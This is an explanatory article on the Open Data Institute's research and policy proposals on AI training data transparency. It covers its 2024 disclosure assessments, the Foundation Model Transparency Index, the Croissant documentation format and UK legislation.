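# The Open Data Institute's Work on AI Training Data Transparency

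## The Open Data Institute and its case for disclosing training data

The Open Data Institute (ODI) is a British non-profit company that studies how organisations collect, share and govern data, and advises them on it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, founded it in 2012. The ODI describes itself as non-partisan and independent of government. Its income comes from commercial work and from grants by foundations and public bodies. For its first decade it was best known for promoting open data, which anyone may access, use and share. Since 2023 it has also studied the data used in artificial intelligence, and how little the companies that build AI models disclose about it.

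This work belongs to a research programme on "data-centric AI", which the ODI launched in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI researchers already used the term to call for more attention to the data that engineers feed into models. The ODI also uses it for the tools, standards, practices and communities around the data. The ODI names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Omidyar among its funders. The McGovern Foundation gave the ODI $250,000 towards the launch, and Omidyar Network, a social venture fund, gave the same sum to the ODI as an institution. Microsoft, an AI developer, was among the collaborators the ODI named at the start. The institute's newest AI initiative, which it described in *The infrastructure we can't afford to overlook in the race for AI* in October 2026, concerns the data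 that governments need before they can use AI in public services. The ODI developed its argument about developers' disclosure earlier, in the programme's first year.

### What there is to disclose

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Developers often build these models from trillions of bytes of data, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). In pre-training, the model first learns general patterns from a very large body of material, much of it copied from the web. GPT-3, for instance, learned partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In fine-tuning, the developer or a later user then trains the model further on a smaller set of data, chosen to shape its behaviour or fit it to a task.

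The difference matters because a company can disclose its data for one stage and not the other. The researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom the ODI cites in a 2024 policy paper, has pointed out that companies that publish anything about their data tend to describe only the fine-tuning sets. The pre-training data is larger and messier, and more likely to contain harmful or copyrighted material. In some tension with Mitchell's point, the ODI also complains in the paper that fine-tuning data is often just as opaque. It calls for detailed information on the contents and provenance of the data at both stages.

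A dataset's provenance is the record of who created it, from what sources, under what terms, and how it changed afterwards. Developers can easily lose information about origin and licence when they merge and repackage existing datasets. MIT News describes one attempt to address this problem, the Data Provenance Explorer, a tool that helps AI practitioners find data suited to their model's purpose.

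The ODI's policy paper takes its list of what a developer should disclose from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring exercise led by Stanford researchers. The list has nine items: the size of the dataset, its source, who created it, how they created it, how and why the developer augmented it, how the developer filtered it, whether it includes copyrighted material, what licence covers it, and what personal information it holds. A developer could disclose all nine without releasing the data itself, and the ODI deals with access to the data separately.

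### The argument

The ODI's researchers made their case in *We Must Fix the Lack of Transparency Around the Data Used to Train Foundation Models*, a 2024 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* by Jack Hardinges, Elena Simperl (the ODI's director of research) and Shadbolt. (An ODI blog post places it in the *Harvard Business Review*, apparently by mistake.) According to the ODI's summary, generative AI systems rely on data sources that are enormous, unwieldy and opaque, and developers do not publicly document what those sources contain or how they use them. Other developers, researchers, ethicists and lawmakers therefore struggle to deal with bias, harmful content, copyright and risks to personal data. Documentation is lacking for both training and fine-tuning data, and for how developers source and label it.

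It is well established that developers disclose little about their training data. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023, covered ten leading models and found data to be among the weakest areas. Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023) called the index a "damning assessment". The ODI's own 2024 assessments had similar findings, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still listed training data among the subjects companies are most opaque about. *Training Data Transparency in AI*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, describes a trend towards less disclosure, especially for commercial models.

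The claim that missing documentation leaves problems unsolved needs more defence, because outsiders can test a finished model for bias or offensive output without knowing anything about its data. Such a test can reveal a problem, but it cannot show whether the cause is a skewed source, a filter that removed too much, or the labelling. It also cannot show whether the developer had any right to use the material. The ODI (2023) made a similar point in the programme's first short paper and the post introducing it. It argued that the scale of the data and algorithms that are hard to inspect can together make AI "unknowable", so understanding a system's limits and possible harms must include investigating its datasets.

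### Who needs to know what

The case is easier to judge when one asks what each group would do with the information, because the groups need different things.

The ODI expects most British technology firms to build products by fine-tuning existing models rather than training their own. Such a firm inherits whatever went into pre-training. It needs to know the data's sources and gaps to judge whether the model suits its customers, and the licence terms to judge its legal exposure. As an example of this legal risk, MIT Sloan cites OpenAI's suspension of the account of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, after allegations that ByteDance had used GPT-generated data to train a competing model, in breach of its licence. People also label much of the training data by hand, some with little protection, and the ODI notes that organisations using models trained elsewhere may have no idea how far they depend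 on this labour.

Regulators have to check training data against the law, and they need information about it in a consistent form so that they can compare companies. This information does not strictly have to be public, because a regulator with the power to demand it can read it in confidence. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI document its data sources. Regulators' needs therefore support mandatory reporting, but support publication only where regulators lack this power or do not use it.

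Rights holders need to know whether a developer used a particular book, photograph or recording, and on what terms. Without that information, an author can neither enforce a right nor sell a licence. When the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of using her voice in a chatbot, she asked for "resolution in the form of transparency". But a general description of sources does not tell individual authors whether their work was used. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, gives the example of OpenAI's disclosure under a Californian law. It lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether a particular work is included. Rights holders therefore need finer detail than most of the other groups, and developers have the most reason to fear them.

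Researchers want to know what the data contains and how it was filtered, so they can trace a bias to its source and compare models on a large scale. They also need to know whether test questions were in the training data, because a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. The 2025 index lists poor reporting of this overlap among the weaknesses in how companies evaluate their models.

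People who use AI systems or are affected by their results may also want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information. The ODI adds that people are far more likely to trust a system if they understand how its developers built it, and that a good explanation should, "in theory", help them decide when to rely on it and when to use their own judgement. This is the weakest part of the ODI's case. Tech Policy Press reports that the AI company xAI, which is suing California over its disclosure law, has argued that consumers do not care about training data. Even if xAI were right, researchers, rights holders and downstream firms would still need this information.

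### An example: LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of several billion links to web images, with captions, that developers have used to train image generators. In late 2023, Stanford University researchers reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. The dataset was already widely used by then, and its maintainers took it down. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) treats these events as a sign of wider problems with how training data is sourced.

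Outsiders could make the discovery because LAION-5B was open to inspection. Finding out which models had been trained on it was harder. A trained model contains no list of its sources, so anyone tracing a dataset's use depends on what developers have published. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) recorded 262 datasets, models and applications and 356 dependencies between them as of March 2023, with LAION-5B among its 64 datasets. But it could include only the links that someone had made public. If a company keeps its sources secret, the lack of a recorded link to LAION-5B doesn't show whether the company used it.

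Taking the dataset down did not change models that had already trained on it. Methods for making a model "unlearn" part of its training often fail to remove the information fully or damage the model in other ways, so the effects of a bad choice of data can last as long as the model does. Disclosing that a model had used LAION-5B would not have been enough to establish whether it had trained on the illegal images, because a developer may take only part of a dataset and filter it first. One would also need to know which part the developer took, when, and what the filters removed. The ODI's list covers these kinds of details under source and filtering.

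The episode is uncomfortable for advocates of openness. LAION drew scrutiny because it had published its dataset, while a company with an equally contaminated private dataset ran much less risk of discovery.

### The developers' objections

OpenAI gave the best-known justification for secrecy when it launched GPT-4 in 2023. It said it would not share details of "dataset construction" and other aspects of the model's development because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Several leading researchers criticised the decision.

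Competition is the easier of the two reasons to understand. Choosing, filtering and mixing data takes skill and money, and a rival who learned the recipe could copy it cheaply. Orr reports that xAI is challenging California's law on constitutional grounds. The company contends that having to expose its trade secrets breaches the Fifth Amendment, and that having to publish any statement is compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The 2025 index suggests that companies also have little commercial incentive to disclose voluntarily. Its researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large AI companies, and found them in the middle of the ranking. They surmised that such companies want to avoid a very low place but gain little from a high one.

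The safety reason is harder to assess, since OpenAI's phrase covers the rest of the model's development as well as the data. LAION-5B is one real example of the danger, because its public list of links to images included links to illegal ones. Privacy raises a similar problem, since releasing a web-scale dataset would also release the personal information in it. Safety and privacy are good reasons not to publish the data, but much weaker reasons not to describe it.

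Companies seldom give legal risk as an official reason for withholding information about their training data, but it probably explains much of their secrecy. The ODI quotes a *Washington Post* investigation that found many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information, copyrighted material and other data taken without consent. Orr argues that copyright suits have given developers an incentive not to disclose, and Tech Policy Press attributes the turn to secrecy to both competition and liability. Intellectual property is therefore at issue on both sides of the dispute, since developers claim trade secrets and authors claim copyright.

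Cost is another fair objection. At an ODI event in October 2024, some participants worried about the expense of applying Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, on a large scale. Reconstructing a dataset's history could also be a lot of work for a small developer, or for anyone documenting an old dataset whose makers kept no records.

### The ODI's reply, and its limits

The ODI has answered these objections mostly in passing. It argues that shared standards and ready-made toolkits should reduce the cost of documentation, and its programme set out to encourage both. Its main answer on privacy and security is that a company can describe its data without releasing it. It in effect treats the fear of what documentation might reveal as a reason to document, since lawmakers and regulators cannot check that a model complies with the law if the company itself has not examined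 the training data.

The ODI's answer to the objection about competition is weaker. Its policy paper borrows a comparison from the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who likens using untested models in public to flying an airliner on experimental fuel and says that rules making airlines disclose what is in the tank "do not hamper innovation". The comparison works well for safety but does not answer the trade-secret objection, because AI developers compete on their data, while airlines do not compete on the composition of their fuel. A better reply would separate facts a rival could exploit, such as the exact proportions of a data mixture, from facts it could not, such as whether the data includes personal information. The ODI's list includes both kinds and does not rank them by commercial sensitivity.

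The ODI describes transparency as a prerequisite for informed decisions and for other measures such as regulation, but concedes that it is no "silver bullet" for the ethical problems of AI or for building trust. The participants in its October 2024 workshop said that figures such as sample sizes were a necessary foundation, but that people also needed to know why a developer had included some data and excluded other data, and what alternatives it had considered.

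Two years later that became the main criticism of disclosure laws. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes that policymakers often want clear, digestible facts about a system, much like a nutrition label. Orr replies that listing what a dataset contains reveals little about why it was included, and so gives people little to contest. For example, the large AI companies run their own web crawlers, and nobody outside the companies knows how these select pages, although research shows that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards tends to make a messy, improvised process look orderly.

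This criticism is an argument for more disclosure, of a kind that is harder to standardise. The ODI's description of disclosure as a "prerequisite" therefore still holds for researchers, downstream developers and the public, who have no other way to get the information. The word is too strong for regulators who can demand documents and litigants who can obtain them through the courts. They can act on information that never becomes public, though they still depend on the developer having kept a record.

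## How the ODI measured disclosure in 2024

The ODI assessed AI developers' disclosure twice in 2024. In the first study, its researchers scored the models behind AI systems that had appeared in reports of harm, using indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). An indicator is one item of information, such as the size of the training data, that an assessor looks for in a developer's public documents. In the second study, the AI Data Transparency Index (AIDTI), the ODI sorted the providers of 22 models into high, medium and low maturity.

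### Systems involved in AI incidents

The first FMTI covered only ten leading foundation models, so it left open how much the developers of other systems disclose. Sophia Worth and colleagues at the ODI examined this question in a study published in September 2024. They drew their sample from the 642 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving AI. Filtering by date and keyword left 135 incidents, and further exclusions left 54 systems. The researchers could identify the underlying model for only 25 of these systems, and they scored only those 25 models.

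More than half the systems were lost at this step, which is itself a finding. Worth and colleagues describe a "hierarchy of transparency", in which information about data depends on information about the system and the model. To find out what data lay behind an incident, someone must identify the system, then the model it uses, and then look for that model's documentation. If the company running the system does not name the model, good documentation by the model's developer does not help. A law that covered only training data would not solve this problem.

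The researchers scored the 25 models on the ten data indicators of the 2023 FMTI. The ODI's policy paper also took its slightly shorter list of indicators from that index.

| Indicator | What the developer needs to disclose |
|---|---|
| Data size | How much data went into the model |
| Data sources | Where the data came from |
| Data creators | Who produced the material |
| Data source selection | How the developer decided which sources to include or exclude |
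| Data curation | How it prepared the data from those sources |
| Data augmentation | What it did to extend or alter the data |
| Harmful data filtration | How it filtered out harmful content |
| Copyrighted data | The copyright status of the data |
| Data licence | The licences that cover the data |
| Personal information | Whether the data includes personal information |

Each indicator is worth one point, so scores run from 0 to 10. A model gets the point only if its public documents contain the information in enough detail. Scores measure disclosure, not the merits of the practice disclosed, so a developer that reports training on copyrighted books gets the copyright point, while one that used only public-domain books and never mentioned it does not.

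The 25 models scored about 2 out of 10 on average. Nine scored zero, so the other sixteen must have averaged about three. The paper gives this share as "9 (40 percent)", but nine out of 25 is 36%. Ten models (40%) had public information on curation, and ten on the filtering of harmful data. Nine (36%) had a figure for data size, and six (24%) had a usable account of sources. Only one (4%) had information on copyright status, and none had information on licences. In a preview of the study, the Open Data Institute also listed personal information among the subjects on which almost none of the systems had any information.

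Developers were thus more likely to describe what they did to their data than to identify the data or their right to use it. This is consistent with fear of lawsuits explaining much of the secrecy, because describing how data was filtered makes a developer look careful, while listing sources may give claimants evidence. But the researchers did not examine motives, and developers may find it easier to describe a procedure than to trace the legal status of millions of documents.

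The figures are imprecise. One researcher did all the coding, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. With only 25 models, changing one judgement moves a percentage by four points. The researchers also did not contact the companies, so the companies had no chance to point to documents that the search had missed. The FMTI's team, by contrast, sent its first scores to the companies and let them reply.

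The sample includes only systems whose failures were reported in English-language news, so it is biased towards well-known products and countries with an English-language press. The researchers did not compare these systems with similar ones that had caused no incident. The study therefore cannot show that secrecy about data makes incidents more likely.

The FMTI's researchers also designed the indicators for foundation models, and many systems in the news are not foundation models. For a model that a hospital trains on its own scans, an indicator about filtering harmful content has little relevance, and a missing point is little evidence of how open the hospital is. By its own account, the ODI said that the results corroborated the FMTI when it presented the study at an AI conference in Philadelphia in February 2025. The study found low disclosure in a different set of systems, which supports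 the FMTI's finding, but it cannot support the choice of indicators because both assessments used the same ones.

### The AI Data Transparency Index

The ODI concluded that nobody was systematically monitoring data transparency across the many kinds of AI system. It wanted its own index to show how disclosure varies between types of provider, based on what people need the information for. Developers already had several formats for documentation, but few researchers had asked what different users need from it, according to the ODI's announcement of a webinar on the index.

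Participants in an October 2024 workshop, part of an event for 45 civil servants, academics, and people from industry and civil society, wanted to know the reasons for data choices. Of the ten FMTI indicators, only the one on source selection comes close to covering this, so the ODI could not meet their request by scoring more models on the same indicators. The participants also raised the problem of serving several audiences with one index. The ODI compared this with environmental impact assessments, which have come to inform both regulators and the public. The comparison is apt but does not solve the problem. An engineer may want the exact filtering method, while a member of the public may want one plain sentence on personal data, and a provider can serve one well and the other badly.

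In the finished index, the ODI placed five model providers in the high band, six in the medium band and eleven, or half, in the low band. According to the ODI's summary, providers in the high band publish detailed, accessible documentation, use transparency tools consistently, and explain their development decisions unprompted. Workshop participants had asked for such explanations. Providers in the medium band met some criteria but were inconsistent across the index's dimensions. Those in the low band shared little or poor-quality information.

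The summary does not name the 22 models or their providers. It also omits the date, the list of dimensions, and the cutoffs between bands. The three bands add up to 22 providers, which suggests that the ODI assessed one model from each, but the summary uses both "models" and "model providers" without explaining how they relate. It also doesn't show whether the eleven low-scoring providers are large or small companies, or how close any of them came to the medium band.

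The summary also describes the low band as "suggesting a general reluctance to be open". Poor documentation is weak evidence of reluctance, because a provider may simply have kept no records or assigned no staff to the task. A legal duty to publish would address reluctance, but a small provider with no records would need tools and help.

In October 2024 the ODI was still planning to launch the index in December, and it presented the findings at the Philadelphia conference on 26 February 2025. Artificial Lawyer almost certainly mistook the announcement for the launch when its *ODI Targets GenAI's Lack of Data Transparency* (2024) reported on 29 July 2024 that the ODI had launched the index. Startups Magazine's *Fundamental issues like a shortage of high-quality data threaten the AI boom*, covering the same ODI white paper, described the index as still in development.

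The webinar announcement calls the assessment of 22 models the "first version" of the index. The ODI planned to add more models, the views of more stakeholders, machine-readable data and interactive maps of AI supply chains, but its list of reports showed no later edition in September 2026. The index therefore cannot show whether any provider has become more open since the assessment.

### Bands and points

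Both the AIDTI and the FMTI reduce many observations to one result. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calls such a measure a composite index, one that captures something complex, such as transparency, as a basis for scoring or ranking. The FMTI's researchers add up 100 indicators worth one point each, whereas the ODI gives an overall judgement of maturity.

A judgement of this kind can take account of quality. Ten scattered technical papers might earn the same points as one clear document containing the same facts, but the clear document serves a reader much better, and the ODI's high band requires documentation to be accessible. Points have the advantage that other people can check them. A company can dispute a particular indicator in its FMTI score, and a reader can see which information is missing. Points also reflect small changes, while a provider can improve a good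 deal without leaving its band.

A high FMTI total does not prove that a company is open about its training data, because the index also covers matters such as energy use, risk evaluation and policies on how customers may use a model. In the 2025 edition, 20 of the 100 indicators concern data, so a company could in principle score 80 while disclosing nothing about its training data. The AIDTI avoids this problem because it covers only data.

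### Disclosure at the end of 2025

The FMTI's third edition, published in December 2025, is more recent than either ODI assessment. Its researchers scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 points out of 100 (given as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* website). The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in any edition, while the image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI received 14 each. The top group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

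The website reports that companies score poorly on disclosing how they acquire training data and what its properties are, such as size and languages. It does not list data processing as a weak area, which fits the ODI's finding that developers describe curation and filtering more readily than data sources.

How much a company discloses seems to depend heavily on who its customers are. On the "upstream" indicators, which cover data, computing power and other resources for building a model, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. A plausible reason is that business customers ask about legal and technical risks before they buy. Releasing a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, is a less reliable sign of disclosure. IBM and AI21 Labs release theirs and averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba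 also do and averaged only 30.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but part of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from changes in the measurement. The FMTI's researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made several others stricter. The new data indicators cover much more than the ten that the ODI borrowed, with twelve on acquisition, three on processing and five on the properties of the data. For most ways of acquiring data, such as licensing it, paying people to produce it or generating it with another model, a company has to name its five largest sources by volume. It also has to state the purpose of each processing method, which partly provides the reasons that the ODI's workshop participants wanted. The new list has no separate indicator for the copyright status of the data or for personal information,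 so the FMTI cannot show whether disclosure has improved on two of the subjects where the ODI found almost none.

The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025. The other nine companies average about 49, so excluding the new ones removes roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline is nevertheless real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, with Mistral down by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Stricter indicators could explain part of those losses, but not the cases in which a company stopped publishing information. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its own report late (Stanford, 2025). It is safe to conclude that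 several large companies became less open, but the difference between the two averages is a poor estimate of how much.

### Public documents and companies' own reports

Another reason for caution is that the FMTI's scores depend partly on whether companies cooperate. In 2023 its researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers gathered the information on six of the 13 companies themselves, and these scored considerably lower than the companies that wrote their own reports.

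*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) criticises this reliance on developers' cooperation and self-reporting. It argues that transparency in practice depends on what people can find and verify, and describes an automated system in which several language models score public documentation for hundreds of models. The criticism is only partly fair, because the FMTI publishes the companies' reports for anyone to read. Still, asking companies for information partly measures how willing they are to answer researchers. Searching public documents, as the ODI did in its incidents study, is closer to an ordinary reader's experience, but the assessor may record information as missing when it was only hard to find.

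Automation could reduce that risk. The FMTI's researchers used an AI agent to look for documents on the six companies that had not submitted reports. They found that it improved the search but did not replace their own work, and they manually reviewed every item it retrieved.

None of these methods tests whether a disclosure is true. In the ODI's incidents study, a developer that wrongly described its dataset as fully licensed would gain a point, while one that admitted it did not know would probably gain nothing. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, warns against accepting claims about licences without checking them. The guide also assesses pre-training and fine-tuning data separately, because a single score can hide that a developer has disclosed only one of them.

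It is also uncertain whether scores change what developers do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes an "impact gap" in disclosure policies between the information developers release and any meaningful change in their practices. There is some evidence that the FMTI influenced developers, since several companies set up internal procedures to prepare their 2024 reports. But participation dropped a year later, which suggests that the influence does not last when taking part is voluntary.

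Checking a disclosure requires access to the data. The 2025 FMTI has an indicator for whether a third party has such access, and another for whether the developer describes the data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. At the Philadelphia conference, Shayne Longpre of MIT, one of the FMTI's researchers, argued for "creating transparency" by auditing datasets instead of waiting for developers to describe them. Auditors can do this with public datasets, as researchers did with LAION-5B, but they need the developer's permission or a legal power to inspect private ones.

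## What the ODI recommends on documentation, provenance and UK law

The ODI wants the people who make datasets and models to record in standard forms where the data came from and on what terms. An auditor with access to a dataset can count and sample its contents, but the files alone seldom show this information. In 2024 the ODI also asked the British government to make reporting compulsory.

### Datasheets and cards

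AI developers use several kinds of document, which differ mainly in what they describe. A datasheet describes one dataset, including why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, its intended uses and who maintains it. A dataset card gives similar information on the dataset's page in a repository such as Hugging Face. A model card describes one trained model, including its intended uses, its test results and, ideally, its training data. A system card describes a product, which may combine several models with filters and search tools.

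Information often disappears between one document and the next. One example involves ROOTS, a large multilingual text collection used in training the open language model BLOOM. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces part of a description of ROOTS, including a warning that the removal of personal information was "still far from exhaustive".

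Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM on its customers' emails, and its model card mentions only BLOOM and the emails. To learn about the personal information left in ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, a reader would have to trace the model back to BLOOM and then to ROOTS. If the system card for the finished product mentions only "a language model", the reader can't identify the model to begin tracing it. This could happen even if every document were accurate, and the ODI's researchers often met this obstacle in their incidents study. Linking each card to the one before it would solve most of the problem.

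Most cards are also written as prose with no fixed structure, so a regulator comparing a hundred of them would have to read them all.

### How Croissant works

Croissant is an open format that makes such descriptions readable by software. A working group at MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released it in March 2024. Elena Simperl co-chairs the group, as she notes in the ODI's *The ODI to help develop an open metadata standard for machine learning*. The ODI therefore has a stake in the standard it urges governments to support, and its policy paper mentions this role.

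A Croissant description is a text file in JSON-LD, a notation for labelled entries whose labels come from a shared vocabulary. Many of the labels come from Schema.org, which search engines already use to interpret web pages. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides the description into four layers. The table shows them for "Westmere Bus Stops", an invented dataset of 6,000 photographs and a spreadsheet about them.

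| Layer | Entries for the invented dataset | What a program can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Name, version, creator (Westmere Council), licence (CC BY 4.0) | Show the dataset in search results |
| Resources | The web addresses and checksums of a photo archive and a spreadsheet, and a rule selecting every file in the archive that ends in ".jpg" | Download the files and confirm that they are the right ones |
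| Structure | Each record has a photo, a date and a damage rating, and photo 0417 belongs to row 0417 | Join each photo to its row |
| Semantics | The damage rating is the label to predict, with 5,000 records for training and 1,000 for testing | Send the right records to a training program |

To use the dataset, an engineer gives the description's web address to a software library. The library checks that the description follows the format, fetches the files and uses the number in each photo's file name to find the matching row in the spreadsheet. It then passes complete records to a training framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Without the description, the engineer would have to write code specifically for this dataset. The council does not have to change its photos or its spreadsheet.

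These entries don't cover how the council obtained the photos or whether passers-by are recognisable in them. Croissant's responsible-AI extension, which Jain and colleagues present, adds 20 properties covering how people collected, processed and labelled the data, what personal information it holds, and its known biases and limits. Westmere Council might enter that volunteers took the photos in spring, that two employees rated each one, that it blurred faces but not number plates, and that few photos show a stop at night. A company building a night-time camera system would then know that it needs other data.

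Nineteen of the 20 properties take free text, and the other takes a date. A program can check whether the entry on personal information is empty, but a person has to interpret what it contains. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February 2026, adds structured provenance and usage policies. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, it uses two existing web standards, PROV-O to record what a dataset derives from and who made it, and ODRL to express permissions and prohibitions. If a researcher cropped the Westmere photos to make a new dataset, its description could include a link to the original that software could follow. Model cards often lack such links.

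### What the format cannot do

Croissant software checks the form of an entry but not whether it is true, so Westmere Council's description of the photos would pass even if the council had no right to license them. The paper by Jain and colleagues appears to contain a real error. Its description of ROOTS, a body of text for training language models, includes an entry for biases that refers to safety ratings "for each conversation". That entry almost certainly belongs to DICES, a set of rated chatbot conversations that the paper describes just before ROOTS.

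Croissant also can't recover information that nobody kept. Akhtar and colleagues asked nine volunteers to describe ten well-known datasets, with three people working on each. The volunteers judged that Croissant captured the important information in 25 of the 30 descriptions. But in seven they reported that some properties were redundant or impossible to fill in, because details such as who had labelled the data were missing from the original documentation or hard to find there. The volunteers' answers overlapped less on the responsible-AI properties (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on the basic ones (0.55). This score measures shared wording, so two correct answers in different words can score low. All nine volunteers came from the Croissant community, and a newcomer would probably find the task harder.

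A bigger limit for the ODI's purposes is that Croissant does not reach datasets that developers keep private, such as the collections of web pages that large AI companies assemble for themselves. These companies could publish a Croissant description and withhold the data, but nothing in the format requires them to. The ODI reports that more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have Croissant descriptions, but this count leaves out those private collections. It also does not show how many publishers have documented provenance or bias, because repositories can produce the basic entries by converting information they already hold.

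The ODI gives no figures for the costs of using Croissant that worried participants at its October 2024 event, but software has since made part of the work easier. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates descriptions of datasets that cannot be uploaded under their own rules, many of them biomedical. The tool includes responsible-AI entries only if a user supplies them. People who know the data still have to establish whether consent was given, where the data came from and how it may be biased, and the ODI's case for transparency depends mostly on this information.

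The Open Data Institute has recommended building documentation into the tools that data teams already use and telling each team member which parts to write. Teams would then not have to reconstruct a dataset's history later.

### The 2024 proposals

In a policy paper published before the July 2024 general election, the ODI asked the next government to encourage the use of dataset cards and similar tools, use them itself, and support Croissant. Such tools and formats leave developers to decide whether to disclose, but the ODI also called for mandatory reporting on training, testing and fine-tuning data, in a consistent form that would let regulators and others compare models.

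The Open Data Institute has likened such documentation to financial reporting. The comparison is good, but company accounts are credible partly because independent auditors check them. The policy paper's recommendations do not include audits, although the ODI praised a bill that would have required them.

The ODI also objected to treating training data as "a singular, static artefact". It wanted information about pre-training and fine-tuning data, and also about data that enters later through reinforcement learning (further training by reward) or retrieval (looking up documents before answering). The ODI's *A data for AI taxonomy* (2024) gives the example of a law firm that lets a model search its case databases and emails. The model's developer could not have included those documents in a report at launch.

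Requiring reports on data used after a model's initial training would extend the duty far beyond large developers to firms that only adapt existing models. The policy paper sets no minimum size for companies that would have to report. A law firm can reasonably tell its clients that a model searches their files, but it has little reason to publish details of those files. The case for public reporting is much stronger for a foundation model, because thousands of companies may build on it.

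The taxonomy could help lawmakers draw such distinctions. Jack Hardinges and Simperl wrote it in October 2024, and the ODI revised it the following February. It sorts data by its role in developing, deploying or monitoring AI, with categories that include synthetic data, benchmarks, users' prompts and registers of the models that governments use. A reporting law could require different information about each, such as which model generated the synthetic data, or who labelled the fine-tuning data. After its October event, the ODI suggested the taxonomy as a starting point for the AI bill that it then expected from the government.

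The ODI concedes that the categories overlap, since retrieval makes it harder to separate developing a model from deploying it. Dodds (2024) points out in *Comments on “A data for AI taxonomy”* that a dataset's contents and the communities that collect and use it also shape it. A reporting form organised only by role would leave out these factors.

The taxonomy also misleadingly lists Common Crawl, the archive of web pages, as an example of an openly licensed training dataset. Most websites are public but not openly licensed, as the taxonomy notes a few lines earlier, and copying them into an archive does not change their owners' rights. A useful provenance report would have to give the terms for the collection and for its contents separately.

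### Does "high-risk" narrow the request?

The ODI's white paper of July 2024, *Building a better future with data and AI*, seems to ask for less than the policy paper, which does not limit transparency to high-risk models. According to the press text that appears in MadTech's *Fundamental issues* (2024), the white paper called on the new government to take five actions, including increasing transparency about the data used to train "high-risk AI models".

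How far the white paper and the policy paper agree depends on what "high-risk" means, which the press text does not define. In the EU's AI Act the term refers mainly to uses, such as sorting job applications, and the Act deals with general-purpose models separately. On that reading, the white paper's request would leave out the models behind general chatbots, which are the policy paper's main subject. If the term refers to the most capable models, the two documents largely agree. A test based on use also suits pre-training data poorly, because developers assemble the data before anyone knows all the ways the model will be used.

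The white paper's wording is therefore narrower, but the ODI probably did not intend to abandon its wider request. The white paper's introduction attributes flaws in generative AI generally to a lack of data transparency. In October 2024 the ODI asked for transparency about "especially high-risk AI models", which prioritises those models without excluding others. A government that wanted to do little could still cite the July wording to exempt most developers.

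### What happened in the UK

The bill that the ODI praised lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in May 2024, before the ODI published the policy paper. It was a private member's bill, introduced by a member of the House of Lords without government sponsorship. It would have required AI providers to give information about their training data to a new regulator called the AI Authority, obtain informed consent when gathering data, and undergo audits. The ODI called legislation of this kind "ambitious but worthwhile". As the ODI describes the bill, the information would have gone to the regulator, so researchers and authors would have gained little unless the regulator shared it.

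The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not require AI developers to disclose information about their training data. When the government introduced it as a bill in October 2024, the ODI welcomed some of it but wanted more specific work on data for AI. Copyright and AI then became a major subject of debate in Parliament, and the final Act requires the government to assess the economic impact of its policy options and to report on copyright and AI, including transparency.

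The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) draws on a consultation that received 11,520 responses between December 2024 and February 2025. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies also supported transparency, but preferred high-level commitments led by industry. The responses are a poor measure of public opinion, because most came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters. The ODI's list of its recent consultation responses does not include one to this consultation.

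The government agreed that greater transparency can help rights holders, but did not propose a law. It plans to develop best practice with industry and experts, monitor the effects of other countries' rules, and use both to inform "any future potential legislation". It also dropped its preference for a broad copyright exception that rights holders could opt out of.

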